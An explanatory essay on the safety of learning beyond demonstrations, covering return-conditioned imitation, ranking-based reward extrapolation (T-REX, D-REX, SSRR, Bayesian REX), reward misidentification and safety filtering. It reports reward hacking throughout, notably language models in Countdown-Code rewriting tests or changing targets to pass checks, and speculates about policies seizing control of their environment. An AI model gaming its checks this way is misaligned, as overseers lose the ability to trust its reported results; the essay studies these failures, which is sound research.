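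One remedy is to reset the target at each step, for example to a return in the top 10 percent of those the demonstrator achieves from the current situation. Each choice then becomes at most ten times as likely as under the demonstrator. But these limits multiply, so a sequence of ten choices can become up to 10 billion times as likely. Advantage labels have the same weakness. If 30 percent of actions carry a positive label, each choice can become at most 3.3 times as likely, but a sequence of ten can become up to about 170,000 times as likely.

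When the requested return is beyond the data, *P*(*g* | *s*) is zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, so there is no defined action distribution for the network to converge to. The network still produces an action, but that action depends on how the network generalizes, not on anything the demonstrator did. It might repeat the best recorded behavior or exaggerate whatever distinguished good attempts from poor ones. Requesting a return that occurs only once or twice in the recordings is almost as risky, because the network has little evidence about what usually precedes it.

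### Three ways to request a high return

An analogy with images illustrates the safety case for return-conditioning. Adjusting an image to maximize an image classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator given the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking cat, because it imitates pictures that people gave that caption.

A policy that imitates high-scoring human attempts should preserve what those attempts have in common, including things the score leaves out. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, the policy should rarely do so, even if the score doesn't penalize it. Because the policy learns from recordings, it also doesn't have to break any vases during training. But its performance is limited to roughly that of the best human performers.

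How much of this protection remains depends on how the user requests a high return. The user can choose a *fixed target*, request a return from the *top percentiles* of the recordings, or use *exponential weighting*. Exponential weighting picks a return *R* with probability proportional to how often it occurs times *e*^*R*, then imitates the attempts that earned it. Suppose that out of 1,000 recorded attempts, 900 earn nothing, 99 honest ones earn 5 points and one earns 20 by cheating:

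| Request | Share of attempts that cheat | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 0.1% | 1 |
| Fixed target of 5 points | 0% | 10 |
| Top 10 percent of returns | 1% | 10 |
| Exponential weighting | more than 99.99% | 1,000 |

The fixed target works well here only because cheating earns a different return. If the cheat also earned 5 points, it would make up 1 percent of the attempts. The percentile target makes the policy a quantilizer, at least in a deterministic environment, and its limit does not depend on what score cheating receives. Exponential weighting gives nearly all the probability to the cheat because *e*²⁰ is about 3 million times *e*⁵. Dividing the returns by a large number first would weaken this effect, as a larger KL penalty does in reinforcement learning.

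### When the policy learns from its own attempts

To outperform the best human demonstrators, the policy has to try things they did not. An *online decision transformer* first learns from recordings, then acts in its environment and trains on its own attempts as well. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) describes a 2022 version by Zheng and colleagues that chooses its actions partly at random and adds a training term that favors variety. The new information comes from the environment, so if the policy trained only on attempts it generated without acting there, it would on average not change.

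A percentile target rises as the policy improves, which is how the policy can exceed its demonstrators. But it can also make imitation less safe, because once the training data include the policy's own attempts, a harmful shortcut can become both high-scoring and common.

Supporters of the method expect this to happen gradually, so that people have time to react, but it could take only a few rounds of training. Suppose the policy trains on its last 10,000 attempts and is always asked for a return in the top 5 percent. By chance, one attempt contains a trick that outscores everything else. That attempt is one of 500 in the top group, so a policy that imitates the group exactly uses the trick 0.2 percent of the time. If 10,000 new attempts then replace the old ones, about 20 contain the trick, which raises its share of the top group to 4 percent. Its share rises to 80 percent in the next round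 and 100 percent in the one after.

People would thus have two rounds to notice the trick while it was still uncommon. Replacing only 1 percent of the data each round would stretch the process to about 36 rounds. Another proposal is to reserve half of the training data for the original human attempts, but this helps surprisingly little in this example. The trick's rate over the first four rounds would be 0.2, 2, 20 and 100 percent, instead of 0.2, 4, 80 and 100 percent.

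A fixed target would work better. If the user always requested a return in the top 5 percent of the human recordings, all the policy's attempts would meet that standard after one round. Training on those attempts would no longer favor the trick, so its rate would stay at 0.2 percent. But the policy would also stop improving, because in this idealized case the rising standard causes both the later gains and the spread of the trick.

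Critics doubt that the change would be gradual. Suppose returns have always been around 100, with a standard deviation of 15, and the policy suddenly earns 10,000. A network that has learned how its environment works might need only that one example to change its whole strategy. It might also learn that taking control of the environment is the surest way to earn exactly the requested return, even a modest one.

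Supporters reply that this misdescribes the training. The program calculates the target from stored attempts, so one outlier hardly moves the 95th percentile. Training also teaches the network to imitate past attempts that got that return, not to maximize the chance of getting it. A network that switched to the trick at once would badly mispredict the actions in the other 499 attempts in the top group.

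The reply is sound for a network that fits its data well. But data on new strategies are scarce, so the network may fit them poorly, and then the critics' worry applies. People could also slow the trick's spread by giving it a low score when it first appears, but only if they recognize it as harmful.

### Who would write a superhuman answer?

A user can request high performance from a language model with a description instead of a number, for example by presenting the text as the work of a brilliant biologist. The training text comes from many kinds of authors, so the request also affects what kind of author the model imitates.

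Suppose a model starts with a probability of one in a million that the author of a biology paper is an advanced AI system. If the paper contains a result that would appear in one in 1,000 human papers and in every AI paper, the author is still about 1,000 times as likely to be a human as an AI. Now suppose the user requests a result so far beyond the field that it would appear in one in a trillion human papers and one in 100 AI papers. The author is then about 10,000 times as likely to be an AI as a human. The model might therefore imitate an AI, or its best guess at one, possibly one posing as a human scientist, in which case the safety case for imitating people would no longer apply.

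These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows where the switch would happen in a real model. It should happen sooner when AI systems wrote more of the training text. Asking for work within the normal human range carries much less of this risk than asking for something no person has done.

Online training might avoid the sudden switch, because the target return rises gradually and the policy imitates its own past attempts. But many small changes, each of which could look harmless, can add up to a system that no longer behaves like a person.

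## Can a reward learned from rankings point past the best demonstration?

Return-conditioning has no training examples with returns above the best one recorded. Reward extrapolation can target higher returns, because ranked demonstrations show how behavior changes from worse attempts to better ones.

The older methods, known as *inverse reinforcement learning*, look for a reward that makes the demonstrator nearly optimal. Suppose a delivery driver stops for coffee on every trip. A reward that makes his trips nearly optimal has to place some value on the stop, so a program that maximizes this reward will stop too. Brown and colleagues say such a reward "justifies" the demonstrations, whereas they want one that "explains" why some are better than others.

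Now suppose the driver's last three trips took 50, 40 and 30 minutes, and he ranks them in that order from worst to best. A reward that subtracts one point per minute fits his ranking, and it gives a 20-minute trip a higher return than any of the three. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero for everything, which inverse reinforcement learning allows because it makes any behavior optimal. That reward gives every trip the same return, so it doesn't fit the ranking.

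Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give an example of what a justifying reward can miss. An expert always picks the best of three options, and the other two differ enormously in quality. A reward of 1 for the best option and 0 for the others justifies the expert perfectly. But if the best option becomes unavailable, a program with this reward has no basis for choosing between a tolerable option and a terrible one. A ranking of all three options would provide that basis.

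They also estimate how quickly comparisons narrow down the possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so ten would eliminate 99.9 percent of them. Real comparisons are less informative because attempts by the same demonstrator resemble one another.

### From twelve ranked games to a policy

Brown and colleagues call their method T-REX, short for Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation. It has five steps:

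1. Collect recordings of several attempts and rank them from worst to best. The recordings must show the situations but need not include the demonstrator's actions.
2. Pick two attempts at random and cut a short stretch of the same length from each.
3. Have a network assign a reward to every situation in both stretches, and add up the rewards for each stretch.
4. Adjust the network so that the stretch from the better attempt gets the higher total. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.
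5. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the finished reward.

If the stretch *j* comes from a better attempt than the stretch *i*, the loss for step 4 is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat R(j)}}{e^{\hat R(i)}+e^{\hat R(j)}},\qquad \hat R(i)=\sum_{s\in i}\hat r(s)$$

where *r̂*(*s*) is the network's reward for situation *s*. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct order. If the better stretch totals 3 points and the worse one 1 point, this probability is 88 percent and the penalty is 0.13. If the totals are the other way round, the probability is 12 percent and the penalty is 2.13.

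Comparing short stretches of play instead of whole attempts provides more training data. Twelve attempts form only 66 pairs, but Brown and colleagues cut 6,000 pairs of stretches from them for most of the Atari games they tested. Some of these pairs are labeled wrongly, because a good game can contain a poor stretch. In these games, they also started the stretch from the better attempt no earlier than the stretch from the worse one, so the network never compared the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one. They hid the on-screen score to keep the network from relying on it.

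The demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning program at various early stages of its training, and the true scores determined the ranking. The results on eight Atari games were:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
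| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best single demonstration, the highest of the three bars, in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures somewhat overstate T-REX's performance because each comes from the best of three training runs, which someone who didn't know the true score could not have picked.

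The demonstrations were also very weak. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with an earlier method whose demonstrations were on average 38 times better. In Seaquest, one of the earlier method's demonstrations scored 101,120 points, while T-REX reached 747. The table therefore shows that a learner can far outperform a beginner, but not that it can outperform an expert.

When simulated robots had to move forward, T-REX beat the best demonstration with two of them but not with a third. The two-legged HalfCheetah traveled 46.9 units after T-REX learned from demonstrations that reached at most 12.5. The one-legged Hopper traveled 15.1 after demonstrations that reached at most 3.7, close to the 15.9 that reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. But the four-legged Ant traveled only 7.3, although one of its demonstrations reached 54.6. Brown and colleagues also added a hand-designed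 penalty for large forces, so the robots' reward did not come entirely from the ranking.

T-REX had mixed results with human data. Trained on twelve ranked demonstrations by novices, it scored 6,869 in Q*bert, where the best novice scored 875, and 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice scored 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero, while the best novice scored 2,600. In another test, paid online workers ranked the program's demonstrations by watching videos. Their majority judgments matched the true order between 59 and 88 percent of the time, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

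### Did the network find the goal?

In some games, the learned reward seems to describe the aim of the game. When Brown and colleagues searched a set of recordings for the Space Invaders screen with the highest predicted reward, they found one with every alien destroyed and the protective barriers intact. No demonstration showed all the aliens destroyed. In Space Invaders and four other games, the predicted reward also kept rising with the true score well beyond the demonstrations' scores.

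In Pong, the learned reward did not point past the best demonstration. The network gave high reward to long games with no clear winner, probably because poor players who lose slowly do better than those who lose quickly. In Q*bert, the learned reward also tracked the true score badly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It did so by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board for points, a trick that no demonstration contained. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward matches the demonstrators' aim.

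### Making a ranking out of noise

T-REX needs someone to rank the attempts. Brown and colleagues removed this requirement with D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). It clones the demonstrator, then makes the clone worse by having it take a random action with probability ε. Attempts with less noise rank higher, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.

For the Atari games, they trained a clone on ten demonstrations and ran it 20 times at each of five noise levels between 2 and 100 percent. For the robots, one demonstration was enough. The method assumes only that the clone is better than random behavior and that more noise makes it worse, and both assumptions held in their tests.

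They also prove a condition under which a learned reward is accurate enough to beat the demonstrator. Let *J** be the highest possible average return under the true reward and *J*_D the average return of the demonstrations. Let *e* be the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. Future rewards shrink by a factor γ per step, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. The learner is certain to beat the demonstrations if

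$$J^{*}-J_D\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The term ε_Φ measures how much the learner's policy and the best policy differ in the features on which the reward depends. This term is unnecessary if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. The learned reward can undervalue the truly best policy by at most *e*/(1 − γ) and overvalue the learner's policy by at most the same amount, so the learner's policy can be worse than the truly best one by at most 2*e*/(1 − γ).

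Beating a skilled demonstrator requires a much more accurate reward than beating a poor one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the best policy averages 90 points. If the demonstrator averages 60, any error in the learned reward below 0.15 is small enough, but if the demonstrator averages 88, the error has to be below 0.01.

The hard part is that *e* covers every possible situation, including those absent from the demonstrations. A policy trained to outperform every demonstrator is likely to reach such situations, and the rankings provide little information about them.

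The next table compares D-REX with the demonstrations and with a reward that ignores them, giving one point for each step the game continues.

| Game | Best demonstration | One point per step | D-REX | Worst demonstration | Worst D-REX game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 | 900 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 | 17 | 62 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 | 37 | 152 |
| Pong | 14 | −5 | −10 | −5 | −21 |
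| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 | 575 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 | 320 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 | 190 | 575 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in six of the seven games and on both simulated robots. But in three of those six games, a reward for staying alive would also have beaten the best demonstration. The other three, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, are better evidence that D-REX learned something from the demonstrations. In Q*bert, the policy again exploited a loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

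In early versions, the policy sometimes exploited the learned reward by staying at the start screen, where it collected a small reward at every step. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding recordings in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. The fix depended on their noticing the problem and knowing that doing nothing is bad in these games.

A more basic limitation of ranking by noise is that it assumes the direction from random behavior toward the demonstrator also leads beyond the demonstrator. This is reasonable when the demonstrator's errors resemble noise, as they may in a half-trained program. The assumption fails when the error is a consistent habit. A clone of the delivery driver stops for coffee on every trip, while a clone that steers at random rarely reaches the café. Coffee stops are then more common in the higher-ranked trips, so the learned reward favors them,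 and reinforcement learning may prolong them. Removing noise without a reward would also preserve the coffee stops, but it would not add to them.

### How much worse is a noisier attempt?

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a flaw in D-REX. Its loss uses only the order of the attempts' noise levels and ignores how far apart they are. They prove that with three attempts, the loss always places the middle one's return exactly halfway between the other two. If the outer attempts have no noise and 100 percent noise, the middle one gets the same return whether it has 1 percent noise or 50 percent.

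They measured what noise really does to trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. Performance usually followed an S-shaped curve, with a steep drop at a noise level that depended on the task. Such a curve accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation on average, compared with 81.2 percent for the assumption behind D-REX. Their method, self-supervised reward regression or SSRR, fits this curve without knowing the true reward:

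1. Use inverse reinforcement learning to get a first policy and a rough first reward from the demonstrations.
2. Add various amounts of noise to the policy and score the resulting attempts with the rough reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve σ(η) to these scores, where η is the noise level.
4. Train a new reward so that its total over each attempt matches the curve, by minimizing the squared difference.
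5. Train the final policy on the new reward by reinforcement learning.

The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. Chen and colleagues also add noise while training the rough reward, because it would otherwise be accurate only near the first policy's own behavior. The true returns on three simulated robots were:

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
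| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, they trained five rewards per robot and used the one that agreed best with the true reward. A real user again could not do this, but the comparison between the methods is still fair because both rewards were chosen the same way.

They also taught a robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The robot's returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball accelerated downward 14 percent more, a sign of stronger spin. These averages cover only successful strokes, and about a quarter of the robot's strokes failed.

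SSRR corrects the distances between noise levels but still relies on noise to generate examples of worse behavior. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that random actions do serious damage only at critical moments and produce a limited range of bad behavior. They tried more systematic ways of making a policy worse, and the resulting rewards matched the true reward at least as well as SSRR's did. The demonstrator's consistent habits remain a problem for any method that treats the undegraded clone as the best example.

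### Going further without a ranking

*Subdominance minimization*, introduced in 2022, needs no ranking because it gets the direction of improvement from a list of measurable costs. It trains a policy to beat every demonstration on every cost by a margin, and penalizes the policy wherever it falls short. Suppose one trip takes 30 minutes and 4 liters of fuel, and another takes 40 minutes and 3 liters. A trip of 28 minutes and 2.8 liters is better than both, whichever cost the driver cares about more. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat, so they soon stop influencing the training. But someone has to list the costs, and the method doesn't protect against harm that is missing from the list.

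*Double exploration*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, uses novelty to guide the learner past the demonstrations. It adds two bonuses to an ordinary imitation reward, one for actions whose value the learner is uncertain about and one for reaching situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Novelty is a useful guide in many video games, where new screens usually mean progress. But it works against safety, because it rewards the learner for doing what the demonstrator did not do.

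A demonstrator may also perform poorly because of the controls. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may have to move one joint at a time, while a program can move them all together. T-REX learns its reward from situations and ignores actions, so the same reward can train a learner with better controls. Brown and colleagues note that their theorem also allows the demonstrator and the learner to have different actions. The learner can then outperform the demonstrator by finding a better way to reach the same goal, although no demonstration tests its extra abilities.

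### A reward that passes its test and fails in use

The usual check on a learned reward is whether it ranks new pairs of attempts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward can pass this check and still produce terrible behavior, a failure they call *reward misidentification*.

The experiment used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. A trained policy made 324 attempts in total across six noise levels, from no added noise to completely random actions. The true reward determined the ranking within each of the 52,326 possible pairs of attempts, so the rankings contained no errors. A network learned a reward from these ranked pairs, and a policy then trained on that reward for a million steps. For comparison, another policy trained on the true reward.

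| Task | New pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one (45.0 versus 3.4 in the reaching task). Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in optimizing the learned reward, so poor policy training does not explain these failures.

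The reaching arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the network had learned to give it a small positive value. Spinning far faster than anything in the data therefore produced a large return under the learned reward. The delivery driver's ranking has the same ambiguity. His quicker trips also had higher average speeds, so a reward for speed fits the ranking as well as a penalty for time does. A car could maximize the speed reward by circling a racetrack forever.

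In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares this kind of error to a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where programs learn to run to the right because the coin is always on the right.

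Tien and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what makes the problem worse:

- *Amount of data.* Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7 to 60.3 percent but at scratching only from 0 to 1.3 percent.
- *Irrelevant inputs.* Removing joint angles and other measurements that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved reaching. It didn't help feeding, because there the network had misused a relevant measurement.
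- *Errors in the ranking.* Noisy preferences sharply reduced performance while accuracy on new pairs stayed high. Some rewards with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behavior than others with 98.5 percent.
- *Missing information.* If the reward network could not observe the food, success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 percent, in a version of the task that otherwise went well. The robot brought an empty spoon to the patient's mouth. A policy with the same limited view still succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward.
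- *Size of the network.* A larger network matched the true reward more closely on the kind of attempts it had learned from, but less closely on the attempts that reinforcement learning produced.

These results also help explain where T-REX worked. Tien and colleagues found that the rewards learned for HalfCheetah were roughly correct given enough comparisons. They attribute this to the simplicity of the goal, which is almost entirely forward speed. A network that learns "faster is better" can extrapolate safely in that task. T-REX scored poorly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pacman, where a player has to navigate a maze while balancing several aims.

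Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this with a KL penalty that discouraged the policy from leaving the kind of situation the reward network had seen, but performance got even worse. The penalty relied on another trained network to estimate the divergence, and the policy exploited that network's errors as well. This is a weakness of the estimate and doesn't count against KL limits in general. For a language model, developers can calculate the probability of each word under the base policy directly, so they don't need a second network that the policy could exploit. But such a limit requires a base policy, which T-REX doesn't have.

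Other remedies change the data. People can remove inputs they know are irrelevant, or supply an important fact directly. Scratching improved greatly when the network received a signal that a proper scratch had just occurred. People can also rank the policy's own attempts as it trains, so that the spinning arm appears in the comparisons and gets a low rank. Tien and colleagues consider this promising but ran only preliminary tests. It would also give up the main convenience of T-REX, which needs people only at the start.

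### Using disagreement as a warning

Many different rewards can fit the same ranking, and T-REX picks one of them. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, keep a large sample of them instead. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarize each situation as a short list of features, then leaves that network unchanged. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights *w*. If Φ*ᵢ* is the total of each feature over attempt *i*, the probability of a set of weights is

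$$P(w\mid\text{ranking})\;\propto\;P(w)\prod_{i\prec j}\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_i}+e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}$$

*P*(*w*) is the probability of the weights before the ranking is taken into account, *i* ≺ *j* means that *j* ranks higher, and β expresses how reliable the ranking is. The program repeatedly proposes a small change to the weights and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new weights fit. It can calculate the totals Φ*ᵢ* once and reuse them, so each check takes little computation, whereas older Bayesian methods had to solve a whole reinforcement learning problem for every proposal. Brown and colleagues report drawing 100,000 sets of weights in five minutes on a laptop.

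We can use the sample to estimate how badly a policy might perform. Suppose we draw 100 rewards for the delivery driver. A quick ordinary route earns between 55 and 65 points under all of them, with an average of 60. Circling a racetrack earns 200 points under the 60 rewards for speed and −100 under the 40 rewards for arriving soon. This averages 80, so a program that maximized only the average return would choose the racetrack. But in the worst 5 percent of cases, the racetrack returns −100, compared with about 55 for the ordinary route. The large gap between the racetrack policy's average and worst case suggests that it is exploiting a doubtful reward.

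Brown and colleagues propose using such bounds to rank policies by risk and detect exploited rewards, and present evidence from Atari games that this is useful. But the warning depends on the sampled rewards disagreeing. If the fixed features do not distinguish "in front of the face" from "behind the head", every reward in the sample will be wrong in the same way. The bound also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. To produce a good policy rather than only detect a bad one, developers could train the policy to maximize the bound, but reinforcement learning would then favor policies that exploit errors in the bound.

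### What the demonstrations no longer prevent

T-REX, D-REX and SSRR all end with reinforcement learning that doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the demonstrator. If the learned reward favors an action that the demonstrator takes once in a billion attempts, or never, the policy can come to take it every time, so the density ratio has no upper limit. The Q*bert trick is a harmless example, since it was absent from the demonstrations and became a routine part of play. Imitation's other safety property is also lost, because the policy is now rewarded for raising a learned score by any means.

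The demonstrations still influence the policy through the reward. On HalfCheetah, Brown and colleagues found that demonstrations of a crawling robot led to a policy that also crawled, but faster. However, a ranking can't show that an action is forbidden if none of the ranked attempts includes it. For example, if no attempt breaks a vase, adding any amount to the reward for each broken vase leaves every attempt's total unchanged, and so the loss is unchanged too. A reward of 1,000 points per broken vase therefore fits the ranking exactly as well as a penalty of 1,000 points.

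Behavioral cloning would at least learn from the same recordings that breaking vases is rare. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also uses this evidence. It assumes that demonstrators are nearly optimal, and demonstrators who left the vases alone would be far from optimal if each broken vase earned 1,000 points. This assumption limits how much a program can improve on the demonstrators, but it also lets the program learn from what they chose not to do. A method that relies only on rankings drops the assumption, which removes the limit but also loses that evidence.

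Adding worse attempts to the ranking can restore part of this information. The noisy attempts in D-REX will probably include some broken vases, which the reward will then penalize. But random actions produce clumsy accidents and hardly ever a skillful fraud that takes twenty correct steps. The ranking would still contain no information about the kind of harm that a capable optimizer could do and a noisy clone could not. If an untested feature is on its list, Bayesian REX would at least leave that feature's value uncertain, which lowers the guaranteed return of any policy that depends on it.

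### Is an inferred intention better than a copied mistake?

Supporters of reward learning can reply that a faithful copy of a driver also copies his accidents, whereas a program that had inferred his wish to arrive safely could do better. The results for D-REX give this reply some support. In six of the seven games, its worst score was higher than the demonstrator's worst. In Seaquest, the learned reward was lowest just before an enemy hit the player's submarine, so the network had learned to detect a danger that the demonstrator failed to avoid.

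Those scores measure safety only as far as the game score does. Twenty test games per training run are also too few to reliably reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 games. And inferring an intention from a ranking assumes that the ranking fits only one. The same ranking may fit both "arrive soon" and "drive fast", and we can't tell from it whether a player who wanted a high score would also have wanted the Q*bert loophole.

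The reply is strongest for simple goals, such as running forward, and for rewards that people have tested by checking the behavior that training on them produces. The experiments by Tien and colleagues show why accuracy on recorded attempts is a poor substitute for such a test. Developers can estimate from the recordings how often a good imitator will repeat a mistake. But reinforcement learning on a learned reward pushes the policy toward the mistakes that the reward scores highest, and those may not appear in the recordings.

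## Can filtered data still teach unwanted behavior?

Filtering avoids one danger of reward extrapolation, because the new policy imitates only attempts that a person or program has made. But those attempts can still teach it to break rules. The score may rank rule-breaking attempts highest, exploits may pass the filter, or attempts with acceptable results may contain reasoning that leads to bad results later.

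### When the best attempts break the rules

Suppose a company records 1,000 car trips and trains a model to imitate the fastest 100. Drivers ran a red light on 50 of the 1,000 trips, and 30 of those 50 are among the fastest 100. The share of trips in which the driver ran a red light therefore rises from 5 percent in the recordings to 30 percent in the training data, even though the filter measured every trip time correctly.

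Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran illustrate this problem with red-light running in *SafeMIL* (2025), but their experiments use simulated robots. In three tasks, a robot should move as fast as possible within a speed limit. In three others, it should circle an area, reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. They took attempts with fairly high returns from a public dataset and labeled them safe or unsafe by their *cost*, a measure of rule violations. In all six tasks, the unsafe attempts had a higher average return, so a filter on returns would favor them.

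| Task | Return, safe attempts | Return, unsafe attempts | Excess cost, plain clone | Excess cost, SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,502 | 2,941 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 129 | 210 | 89.8 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 1,865 | 2,865 | 38.5 | 0.9 |
| Circle | 39.2 | 50.2 | 83.4 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 22.7 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Button | 27.7 | 30.1 | −10.7 | −10.3 |

The excess cost is the difference from a reference policy that trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeMIL, the method in the last column, receives neither. It has 50 recordings that someone has labeled unsafe and 200 unlabeled ones, some safe and some not. It works as follows:

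1. Draw a group of 128 short stretches from the unsafe recordings and another group from the unlabeled ones.
2. Have a network predict a cost for every action, and adjust it so that the unsafe group gets the higher average cost.
3. Clone the unlabeled recordings, giving each a weight of *e*^(−*C*/β), where *C* is its predicted total cost and β sets how strongly cost matters.

The loss in step 2 has the same form as T-REX's, but with a cost instead of a reward. SafeMIL compares groups of recordings because a single unlabeled recording may be just as unsafe as a labeled one, while a group of 128 almost certainly includes some safe behavior.

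SafeMIL reduced the excess cost in five of the six tasks, although its return was lower than the plain clone's in four. In the circling task, a variant of T-REX was much safer, with an excess cost of 4.8.

The same team's second method, *OSIL* (2026), handles recordings with any level of safety cost, not just safe and unsafe ones. It adds a penalty to the cloning loss for actions that a network predicts will lead to high costs later. Plain cloning of the high-return recordings again produced both high returns and high safety costs. Across the six tasks, OSIL beat the best alternative on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8.

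Both methods need examples of what to avoid. In the circling task, OSIL became less safe as the number of unsafe recordings fell from 50 to 5. In another *OSIL* test, the examples to avoid included merely poor attempts as well as unsafe ones, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. The car company could therefore teach its policy to stop at red lights by collecting examples of violations, but those examples would not help with a rule whose violations nobody had collected.

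OSIL also lacks one of imitation's safety properties because it trains the policy to lower a learned cost. The policy can therefore take an action more often because the network underestimates its cost. SafeMIL, by contrast, only changes how much each recorded attempt counts.

### When exploits pass the filter

In the driving example, someone who looked for red-light violations could find them. An attempt can also pass a filter by corrupting the check. Raising a score without doing the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

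In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment for studying this. The model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. It can edit two program files, one that holds its answer and one that tests the answer. It can write a correct expression, or it can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The proxy score is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt counts as reward hacking if its proxy score is 1 and its true reward is 0.

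The demonstrator was o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its solutions and discarded those that failed the test. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2 percent, or roughly 190, were exploits. The model sometimes cheated without being asked when it could not find a correct solution, and the filter kept these attempts because they passed the test.

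The team then trained eight open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning on the proxy score directly, only two of the eight learned to cheat. They first trained the other six to imitate the filtered solutions, and cheating was still close to zero after this round. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it rose to between 80 and 90 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent.

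The 1.2 percent of exploits therefore gave later reinforcement learning some cheating to reward, but did not make cheating common by themselves. Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles, or 256 in total. A model that cheats in 1 percent of attempts produces two or three exploits per update, while one that cheats once in 100,000 attempts produces one about every 390 updates. If the model cheats mainly on puzzles it can't solve, an exploit may also be the only one of the eight attempts at a puzzle that earns a reward.

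To separate the effect of the share of exploits from that of the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5, 10 or 20 percent were exploits. All three small models they tested began cheating earlier when the share was larger. In Llama-3.2-3B, cheating eventually reached about 80 percent with each of the three sets. The same model had stayed below 20 percent after training on the full set, even though that set contained more exploits (about 190) than the 5 percent set (100). This supports the team's view that the share of exploits matters more than their number, at least for small models.

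The exploits also determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had imitated o4-mini first, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target. Denoising by lowering the temperature amplifies a model's most common behavior. For Qwen2.5-7B that behavior was by then cheating, so its cheating rate rose from 85 percent at a temperature of 1 to 96 percent under greedy decoding.

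### Do models learn more than the trick they saw?

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the trained models had learned more than how to overwrite one test file, a habit that would be easy to contain. They gave the models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, showing them up to three tests and hiding the rest. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4 to 41 percent in a version specialized for coding. The models also cheated in a different way. For example, a program that should have added up squares just returned the expected answers for the two lists in the visible tests.

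Another language model labeled which solutions were exploits, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. The prompt specified that only passing the tests would count, which may have encouraged cheating. On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming site, the rates after training were only 10 to 14 percent.

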